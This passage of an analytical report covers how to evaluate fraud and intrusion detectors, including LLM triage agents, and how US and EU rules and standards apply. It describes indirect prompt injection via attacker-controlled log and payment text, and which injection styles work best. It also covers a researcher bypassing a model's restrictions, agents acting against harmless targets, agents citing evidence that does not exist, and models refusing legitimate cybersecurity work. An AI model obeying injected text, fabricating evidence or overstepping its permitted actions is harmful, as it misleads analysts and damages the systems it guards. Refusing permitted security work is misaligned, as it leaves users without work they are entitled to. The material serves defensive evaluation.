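Suppose an agent receives the alert about the 900 megabytes that left the accounts department at night. It might look up the destination, check who was logged in, find that a new backup program started at 2:05 a.m., and close the alert. With more permissions, it could also isolate the computer. Closing an alert also counts as acting alone if nobody reviews the decision.

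*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Amazon Web Services ran on its own incident response agent. The 794 test cases replay 129 patterns from real incidents in a controlled cloud environment. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. If it did equally well on the example network, it would still send the analysts about 2,660 of the 10,000 daily false alerts, eleven times as many as they can read.

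Fraud teams have less published evidence. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 18 sources on fraud and investigation. One describes an agent that investigates card fraud in about seven steps and was tested on 500 investigations. None of the 18 sources gives a clear time per decision, the monetary cost per decision, or whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *AMLBench* (2026), from November, covers a related task, in which an agent traces laundered money across a blockchain by choosing which transfers to follow.

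### Language models against classical detectors

A language model can also replace the detector itself. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (September 2026), Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to read each flow record as a line of text. They used two public datasets from different networks, with equal numbers of attack and legitimate flows and the same 29 features. To test evasion, they moved each attack flow's features part of the way towards those of the average legitimate flow.

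| Test | Measure | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test on UNSW-NB15 | F1 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Train and test on CIC-IDS2018 | F1 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Train on UNSW-NB15, test on CIC-IDS2018 | F1 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Train on UNSW-NB15, test on CIC-IDS2018 | False-positive rate | 27% | 78% |
| Train on CIC-IDS2018, test on UNSW-NB15 | F1 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Attack flows moved 20% of the way | F1 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
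| Attack flows moved 50% of the way | F1 | 0.772 | 0.945 |

RoBERTa's F1 of 0.658 on the second network is slightly lower than the 0.667 a detector would get by flagging everything in a test with equal numbers of each class. When the training and test networks were swapped, both models caught less than 4% of the attacks.

XGBoost's lead on the second network is probably smaller than reported. Atif and Ali tried three sets of features, kept the one that gave XGBoost its best result on that network, and then reported the comparison on the same data. With the other two sets, XGBoost's F1 there was below 0.05. They report no such search for RoBERTa.

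RoBERTa's lead under evasion calls for similar caution. When the test moved every attack flow 20% of the way towards the same point, XGBoost caught 45% of them and RoBERTa about 94%, and both wrongly flagged under 1% of legitimate flows. But the test used only that one point, wasn't designed to beat RoBERTa in particular, and changed the flows' features rather than their packets. RoBERTa's results also come from a single training run.

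A language model may be too slow to serve as the detector anyway. RoBERTa processed on the order of 100 flows a second, while XGBoost processed roughly 5,800 times as many, and the example network averages 116 flows a second. A language model is easier to use after the detector, where it would read about 10,000 alerts a day instead of ten million flows.

### How well agents investigate

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models can interpret malware reports and threat intelligence. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) argues that such questions do not require a model to extract evidence from raw logs. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) does require an agent to search logs, and contains 57 log tables and 7,542 questions. Because the questions are supplied, it does not test whether an agent can work out what to ask about a new alert, as an analyst must.

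Newer tests more closely resemble the job. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 25 incidents to analyse. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, but all of them in only eight incidents. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on cloud machines that an attacker had already broken into. The models reliably found the problems that had raised alerts, but had trouble finding other problems and repairing all the damage.

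*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell from log excerpts how far an attack had progressed. The models chose from four answers, one of which was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 44%, and GPT-5.4 scored 33%, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither this test nor the one by Jajodia and colleagues includes Claude Fable 5 or anything newer. Scores have been rising fast. GPT-4o scored 58% on a set of questions on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet later scored 82%. A buyer should therefore test the current model rather than rely on these figures.

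The most detailed study of triage is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, which replays a four-day attack on a simulated company. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs and decides whether to close the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. Five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, each closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. Asking the model to check its own work led to more errors. In one design, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

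A sixth design, AIDA, splits the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision, and the second challenges that decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the final decision, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, the example network's analysts would receive about 204 alerts a day, which is within their limit of 240, and 87 of those alerts would be true. At 11 US cents per alert, the agents would cost around $1,100 a day.

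That would be enough to make a detector usable even with a false-positive rate 67 times its limit, but the test sample was easy to separate. Two rules about web server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only those two kinds of alert would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which beats AIDA, although nobody could have known in advance which rules to choose. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

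### Agents that act too soon

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models the power to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker kept advancing.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
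| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they had identified the real threat correctly. They also acted against harmless targets, which a test that graded only their diagnosis would have missed. The instructions listed every available action with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Every incident contained a real attack, so the experiment cannot show how often an agent would disconnect something when there was no attack.

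### When the evidence contains instructions

Attackers write some of the text an agent reads. An intruder chooses the web addresses and user names in a request, and the sender of a bank transfer writes its reference. An ordinary detector turns such text into numbers, but a language model receives it in the same form as its instructions and may follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection. For instance, a payment reference could claim that the bank has already approved the transfer.

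Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added four kinds of hostile text to synthetic security logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The table shows how often the most successful kind of text worked for each task, out of 120 malicious logs. The last two defences also include the marking in the second column.

| Task | No defence | Attacker's text marked as untrusted | Suspicious phrases removed | Answers limited to fixed options |
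|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Averaged over all four kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed options. This average makes the defence look better than it is, because two of the four kinds almost never worked and an attacker would not keep using them. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions failed every time in classification, while false claims of authority and imitated formatting were more effective. In most of the successful attacks on summaries, the summary omitted or played down the malicious activity without labelling the event harmless, so software that looks for a wrong label would miss these attacks.

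Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

The setting affects resistance to prompt injection as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* says Anthropic reports no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general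 test. No successes in 129 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. None of these newer tests used security logs or payment records. In Barnes's incidents, text tailored to the case misled the four models 15% to 25% of the time.

A team should therefore assume that some hostile text will manipulate the model, and limit the harm it can do. The software can leave free text out of the model's input when the decision does not need it. A fixed rule that sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts also helps, because text written for the model cannot override it. An agent that reads customers' messages should not have permission to change the list of trusted accounts.

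### Unsupported answers and changing models

A model can reach a correct answer by relying on evidence that does not exist. Wang and colleagues also graded the reasoning behind each answer. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers had reliable reasoning, compared with 82% of GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 was right less often. In one case, Claude correctly concluded that an attack was running commands, but it cited the start of new processes as proof, and the logs contained no commands. When the evidence was insufficient, every model gave a definite answer at least half the time. Among the weaker models that Jajodia and colleagues tested, fabrication was one of the three most common causes of failure.

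An agent may also give different answers when run again on the same case. Wang and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several runs did not consistently improve results with two small models. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the design that voted over three runs closed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

Changing the model can matter more than any other design choice. With AIDA's instructions unchanged, F1 ranged from 0.098 to 0.952 across five freely available models, and the best was one of the smallest. A supplier can change an online model without notice, and one product name may cover two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Another tester reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions. GPT-5 also refused some legitimate analyses, until Jajodia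 and colleagues used a known trick to get around its restrictions. A security team can't depend on such tricks, so its software must treat any alert the model refuses to analyze as unread, not closed.

Published scores may also be too high because the models saw the test cases during training. Jajodia and colleagues took their incidents from public training sites, where anyone can read the solutions. They reworded the descriptions, removed names and renamed files, and ran a separate test on cases published after the models' training ended. A buyer's own closed cases are a better source because they were never public.

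### Criteria for an agent

Some guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic models, so a bank may have to write its own criteria. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of closed cases | Run the agent five times on each of 500 cases with confirmed outcomes | No real attack closed in any run, with at least 59 independent attacks among the cases |
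| Hostile text | Add misleading text to the fields that attackers control, and let testers adapt it | No high-risk alert closed and no forbidden action taken, whatever the model's answer |
| Narrow permissions | Try every forbidden action from the agent's own account | The other systems refuse all of them |
| Reversible actions | Undo each permitted action during a drill | Normal service within the time the organisation has set |
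| Logged evidence | Check 100 conclusions against the records they cite | Every record exists and supports the conclusion, and no alert is closed on empty searches alone |
| Retesting | Repeat the replay and the hostile text whenever the model, instructions or tools change | The same marks as before the first release |

The replay must give the agent the logs as they stood when the alert arrived. If the agent can search the ticket system, it may find the analyst's conclusion, which is a form of data leakage. Repeated runs matter because an agent that wrongly closes a case one time in ten has a 10% chance of being caught in one run, and still only a 41% chance in five. At AIDA's price, all 2,500 runs would cost about $270, which is too little to justify skipping the retest.

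Retesting also has to cover changes the buyer makes. *REFINE* (2026) argues that an agent's fixed instructions stop matching an organisation's priorities. Its method revises the instructions using past errors, and accepts a revision only if the agent catches every high-risk alert in a set of past cases. Because those cases were used to choose the revision, the buyer needs different ones for the retest.

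Most of the criteria for ordinary detectors apply unchanged to language models and agents, including the limits on workload and error rates, the sample sizes, random audits of closed alerts, release in stages and the withdrawal plan. The requirement to record training data does not, because a bank cannot trace the data behind a model that another company trained on text from all over the internet. The bank can instead record the exact model version, the instructions, the tools and everything the agent read in each case. If the supplier will not identify the version or give notice of changes, the agent should only advise people.

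## Compare the evidence with existing standards and law

Regulators require little of this evidence from banks or network operators. The rules depend on the country, on whether the organisation is a bank, and sometimes on whether the detector is a language model. Many are voluntary, and few mention that an attacker may try to fool the model. For each rule, an assessor needs to know whom it binds, what evidence it requires before the detector is deployed, and whether that evidence includes a test against an attacker.

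### Ordinary models at American banks

The main American text on ordinary learned detectors is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's version of the guidance, *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), also withdraws several older documents, including one from 1997 on credit scoring.

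The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. No bank has to follow it, and the regulators write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, the regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

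SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Logistic regression presumably qualifies, so an American bank can avoid the doubt in Europe about whether it counts as AI. Fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not qualify. The regulators also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving.

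Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but the guidance allows an exception for an urgent business need. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception makes sense for fraud detection. If a new scam costs 20,000 euros a day, waiting three months for a shadow trial and its disputes would cost 1.8 million euros. The bank could instead let the unvalidated detector send text messages immediately but not refuse payments until the trial ends.

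The regulators mention out-of-time tests, which train a model on past data and test it on later data, but they do not mention keeping each attack campaign or fraud ring on one side of the train-test split. They also recommend comparing the model's output with real outcomes, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. SR 11-7 had called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the bank decide how often.

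The guidance's sections on testing, validation and monitoring never mention attackers. They list changes in products, clients and markets among the reasons a model may stop working, but these differ from deliberate evasion, such as a gang discovering that 250-euro payments pass. A bank could follow all of the guidance without testing whether attackers can evade its model.

The regulators give better advice on models that banks buy from vendors. They accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but still recommend that the bank validate the product, find out what data the vendor used to develop it, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes.

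The footnote about unsafe practices may also be of limited use. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) describes an August 2026 rule in which the OCC and FDIC reorganised supervision around material financial risk. In the earlier example, a drop in recall that went unnoticed for 30 days cost the bank 1.2 million euros. For a bank with 30 billion euros in assets, that is 0.004% of assets, so an examiner might struggle to call it material. Wrongly refusing thousands of customers might cost the bank even less.

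### Guides for bank examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) filled part of the gap that SR 26-2 had left for language models and agents. It introduces a framework for examiners of large national banks. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for all AI, regardless of capability.) The OCC lists fraud detection among the framework's uses, but describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the principles in SR 26-2 already apply to other models.

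The framework is written for examiners and sets no enforceable standards for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It may still influence what banks do, since Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance.

Its most useful idea is that examiners may rank risk by the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By that standard, Michigan's MiDAS would have ranked near the top, because it billed people for fraud without human review.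 But under SR 26-2, a bank's equivalent would probably not count as a model, because MiDAS used fixed rules.

The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human involvement that banks often confuse. According to Morrison Foerster, a human in the loop approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and can intervene in practice. Reviewing a refused payment only after the customer complains meets neither definition.

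Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document an agent's purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it could take and when a person has to review or suspend it. For more autonomous uses, the bank may test how it would contain, suspend and recover from a failing agent. Monitoring may cover rare but very harmful events as well as average performance. The bank may also treat an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, the ways an attacker could get in. Much of this matches the criteria for agents in the previous section, but nearly every recommendation is phrased as something a bank "may" or "could" do, so an examiner could not rely on these recommendations alone to show that a bank broke a rule by having no plan to withdraw an agent.

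State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most of these banks are far below the $30 billion mark. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the agencies' umbrella group, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The guide also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. A small bank that buys its detector could use the guide's list of documents before signing a contract, while it still has some leverage over the vendor.

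The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is more detailed. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, counts 230 control objectives in it, covering areas such as data, validation, monitoring and outside suppliers. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, which Independent Banker's *Treasury releases two AI resources* describes as an adaptation of a general framework from NIST. Lowenstein Sandler stresses that many of the controls call for evidence that should survive an audit. The framework is therefore a good guide to what records to keep, but the bank still has to choose its own pass marks for the detector.

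### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its requirements for high-risk systems are closer to the criteria in the earlier sections than anything in the American guidance. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before use against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and withdraw or correct any that break the rules.

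However, most fraud and intrusion detectors are outside the high-risk class. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". This exception makes little difference to detectors for card payments, because nothing else on the list covers card payments and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive. The exception matters more for loans, where a fraud model and a credit model may use the same information.

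The Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains how they would apply the exception. A system stays outside the high-risk class if its main purpose is detecting fraud. Anti-money-laundering systems also stay outside unless they are also meant to assess credit. Life and health insurance have no such exception, so a system that prices health insurance is high-risk even if it also detects fraud, though a genuinely separate fraud detector would not be.

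Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. It also treats several linked systems, including agents, as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A lender therefore could not avoid the classification by splitting a credit model into a "fraud" part and a "pricing" part that together decide who gets a loan.

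The exclusion for cybersecurity has a weaker legal basis. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, but recitals only help courts interpret the articles. An intrusion detector that alerts a power company's analysts fits the exclusion well. If the same product can also shut down a turbine to protect nearby staff, it is no longer intended solely for cybersecurity, and the company should take legal advice.

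Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and it contains no exception for fraud. A model like the one in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal would probably be high-risk, even though staff checked the applications it flagged. MiDAS might again not have been covered, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people.

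The EU amended the Act in 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It delays the start of duties for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on euaiact.com. Recital 58, which discusses fraud detection in financial services, is unchanged, according to the same site's *Recital 58*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That may help a European bank that wants to compare false-positive rates between groups but does not know which customers belong to which group.

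The Act therefore requires protection against evasion and poisoning for credit scores, but not for most fraud and intrusion detectors, even though attackers deliberately try to deceive them. One reason is that wrongly denying somebody a mortgage can do more harm than wrongly refusing a card payment. Another is that a bank facing a new kind of fraud may need to change its model within days. An assessor at a bank should not take "not high-risk" to mean that somebody has judged the detector safe, because the classification depends on the detector's purpose and doesn't require anyone to have tested it.

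The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies to these detectors. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives the person a right to human intervention. Refusing one grocery payment probably does not have such an effect, but closing somebody's only bank account might.

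### Fraud ceilings for European payments

European payment law already contains a rule very close to a readiness criterion. When people pay online, they normally have to prove who they are in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. This check, called strong customer authentication, stops a lot of fraud, but some customers give up halfway. Since September 2019, a payment provider has been able to skip it if a real-time risk analysis finds nothing suspicious and the provider's own fraud rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.

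| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over 90 days. The provider must include the payments it did authenticate. The risk analysis must also check for warning signs such as abnormal spending, an unusual device, traces of malware or a strange location. Fraudsters on criminal forums already know how to fake some of these.

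The example bank can work out which ceiling its detector would meet. Suppose all its payments are remote card payments, averaging 40 euros each and totalling 40 million euros a day, and each fraud is worth 200 euros. Suppose also that the bank skips authentication for every payment the detector passes, and that authentication stops every fraud the detector flags.

| Threshold | Recall | Frauds missed per day | Fraud rate by value | Largest payment that can skip authentication | Genuine payments flagged per day |
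|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 400 | 0.20% | None | 999 |
| Middle | 80% | 200 | 0.10% | 100 euros | 4,995 |
| Low | 90% | 100 | 0.05% | 250 euros | 19,980 |

The bank could skip authentication for payments of up to 500 euros only if it missed no more than 20 frauds a day, which requires a recall of at least 98%.

The rule lets a provider use the exemption for payments of a given size if its measured fraud rate is below a set ceiling. A provider that exceeds the ceiling must tell the regulator immediately and explain what it plans to do. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until its rate has been back under the ceiling for a quarter. An independent auditor must review the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year, and this auditor must be external in the first year and at least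 every three years after that. No other instrument here combines a numerical limit, an audit and a rule for withdrawing the exemption.

One weakness of the ceiling as a test of a detector is that it ignores false positives. The bank could move from the middle threshold to the low one and gain the right to skip authentication for larger payments, but it would flag about 15,000 more genuine payments a day. That does little harm if flagged customers only have to enter a code, but if the bank refuses flagged payments, the rule rewards it for turning away honest customers.

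The ceiling also applies to the fraud rate of the whole system. A provider that authenticates nearly every payment can have a very low fraud rate even with a poor detector, because the rate hardly depends on the detector. The provider can then start skipping authentication based on a rate it achieved with authentication in place.

The measurement is also slow. If recall drops from 80% to 60% on 1 July and stays there, the fraud rate rises to 0.20%, but the bank may not lose the exemption until the end of December. By then the additional fraud will have cost about 7.4 million euros, and late disputes could delay discovery further. Deng's random audits would give an earlier warning if the results came back quickly.

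The bank would probably react long before December, because it pays for much of this fraud. European law generally protects customers from losses on unauthorised payments when their bank did not require strong authentication. Michigan's unemployment agency had the opposite incentive, since it could collect money from people it wrongly accused. An outcome ceiling works best when the organisation that controls the detector also loses money when the detector is wrong.

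These ceilings still apply, but the EU is replacing the law behind them. Its Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The Commission's original proposal left the exemptions to technical standards drafted by the European Banking Authority, so the ceilings could change when the authority rewrites those standards. Under the agreement, providers would have to refund customers who authorised a payment because a criminal had posed as their bank. Providers would therefore lose more money when a detector misses this kind of fraud, in which the real customer uses the usual device and passes every authentication check.

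### Security law and security standards

Network operators have no equivalent of the fraud ceiling, and it is hard to see how a regulator could set one when nobody can count undetected intrusions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms selected by supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. These tests assess the firm's defences as a whole. The law sets no detection rate, and a few staged intrusions every three years are too few to measure one.

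From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require suppliers of intrusion detection and prevention systems to have an outside body assess their products before selling them in the EU. The assessment covers the product's own security, such as whether the supplier finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so a detector that misses most intrusions could still pass.

The main standards are voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends testing a system under conditions similar to those in which it will operate, monitoring it in use and having a way to switch it off. It applies to any AI system and leaves each organisation to set its own limits. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is more specific. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and responding to attackers who use AI. The first two apply to a machine-learning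 intrusion detector, because it defends a network and attackers have a reason to target it. NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning gives testers common terms but does not set a level of resistance that a system must reach.

ETSI, a European standards body, has the most concrete requirements on attacks against the model. Its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, grew out of a British code of practice from January 2025. It covers a system from design to disposal, including threat models, security tests before release, records of training data and monitoring for signs of tampering. Many of its provisions use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that adopt the standard or accept it in a contract. A buyer can therefore cite EN 304 223 in a contract to give the vendor specific duties on poisoning and supplied components,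 which SR 26-2 barely covers. The standard does not set a minimum detection rate for intrusions.

In 2019, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote advice for organisations considering buying intelligent security tools. It helps them ask whether they need AI at all, what data the tool depends on and whether they have the people to run it. These questions are still worth settling before a sales meeting. However, the advice predates agents that can investigate alerts, and buyers also need the NCSC's later principles on machine learning security, which deal with attacks on models.

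### Technology readiness levels

NASA developed technology readiness levels to describe how far a technology has progressed from an idea to something that works in space. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted them in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). Their scale runs from level 0, for first principles, to level 9, for deployment. A project moves up only after a review, and reviewers can also send it back to an earlier level. A card records the project's purpose, data, tests and known problems. At level 8, just before deployment, the tests include shadow mode and canary releases.

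This discipline would prevent some of the failures described in earlier sections, such as a model whose data nobody can trace. But the scale measures how finished a system is, not how much authority it should have. A fraud detector that has run for years at one bank could be at level 9 there, yet should run only in shadow mode at a bank whose customers travel more. The scale also has no fixed error limits, since each project sets its own requirements.

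Lavin and colleagues worked from examples that include medical diagnosis, satellite images and particle physics. None of these fields involves fraudsters who try one payment after another. An organisation that uses the scale for a detector should add an evasion test to the reviews before levels 8 and 9, and repeat it after major updates. The framework is published research that anyone can use, and no authority certifies that a product has reached a given level.

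### Independent product tests

Some organisations test security products with staged attacks, which gives buyers evidence from outside the vendor's own laboratory. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the best-known series. Its 2024 round imitated two ransomware groups and North Korean hackers, and measured false alarms for the first time. MITRE publishes detailed results without ranking the products.

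Three attackers are far too few to estimate recall. If each counts as one independent attack, a product that detects all three has shown only that its recall is at least 37%, with the usual 95% confidence. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives uses 50 attack scenarios in one of its tests of business products. Detecting all 50 would support a recall of at least 94%, provided that the scenarios are independent and resemble the attacks the buyer will face.

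MITRE usually announces before each round which attackers it will imitate, so vendors can tune their products to those attackers' methods. This has much the same effect as data leakage. Participation is also voluntary. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne all stayed out of the 2025 round, so buyers had no results for some of the largest suppliers.

These tests cover whole products, including their handwritten rules, on the tester's own machines. They are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist and may reveal that a product generates too many alerts for its users to handle, but they cannot replace a trial on the buyer's own network. Fraud detection has no well-known public test of this kind, partly because a realistic one would require banks to share transaction records.

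### Flexible guidance or binding thresholds

American regulators moved towards flexibility in 2026. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports on a speech by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure that AI systems operate safely.

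The bank and network examples support part of that case. The bank's limit on false positives was 1 in 1,000 and the network's was 1 in 67,000, so a single legal limit for every detector would be either too loose to be useful for the network or too strict for the bank to meet. A fixed limit can also go out of date before lawmakers change it.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* suggests that supervisors could put more weight on continuous monitoring, audits and real-time circuit breakers, because banks may find it harder to test every scenario before deployment. No test covers every attack, but monitoring often has to wait weeks for labels. The argument is therefore much stronger for circuit breakers that don't need labels, such as a spending limit on each card.

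An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticised the new guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI by themselves. The OCC's framework has since addressed some of these concerns, but banks are not obliged to follow it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. She argues that these policies could hinder oversight as AI-enabled risks grow.

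The best reason for binding limits is that the people a detector harms often have no say in how it is set. Voluntary guidance also puts careful organisations at a disadvantage, because a bank that pays for evasion tests competes with banks that don't. The payment ceilings are evidence that a numerical limit can work, at least where somebody can count the failures.

A second ceiling, on the share of genuine payments that a provider refuses, would stop providers from meeting the first by blocking honest customers. Providers could measure that share by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments. Public agencies could face a similar ceiling on the share of their fraud findings that are wrong, estimated from a random sample of cases rather than from appeals.

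Lawmakers could require vendors of intrusion detectors to publish test results instead of setting a recall figure. Vendors would report how many independent attacks they tested, how many the detector caught, and how many false alerts it raised in a normal week. Lawmakers could also require them to disclose the resources testers needed for each successful evasion, so that buyers could compare these with their own threat models.

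The table below shows which criteria the law already covers and which the organisation must impose on itself. "General" means that an instrument covers the wider subject, such as testing or security, but sets no test for that particular problem. The table omits the state examiners' guide, the NCSC's advice and the product tests because they supply questions or evidence rather than conditions that a detector must meet.

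| Instrument | Error limits | Leakage-free tests | Evasion | Poisoning | Automation | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Advised, set by the bank | Advised, as out-of-time tests | Absent | Absent | Absent | Advised | General |
| OCC framework | Advised, set by the bank | General | General | General | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Required, set by the provider | General | Required where appropriate | Required where appropriate | Required, as human oversight | Required | Required |
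| EU payment ceilings | Required, for fraud only | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required, for skipping authentication | Required | Required |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advised, set by the organisation | General | General | General | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Absent | Absent | Advised | Advised | General | Advised | General |
| Technology readiness levels | Advised, set by the project | General | General | General | General | Advised | Advised |
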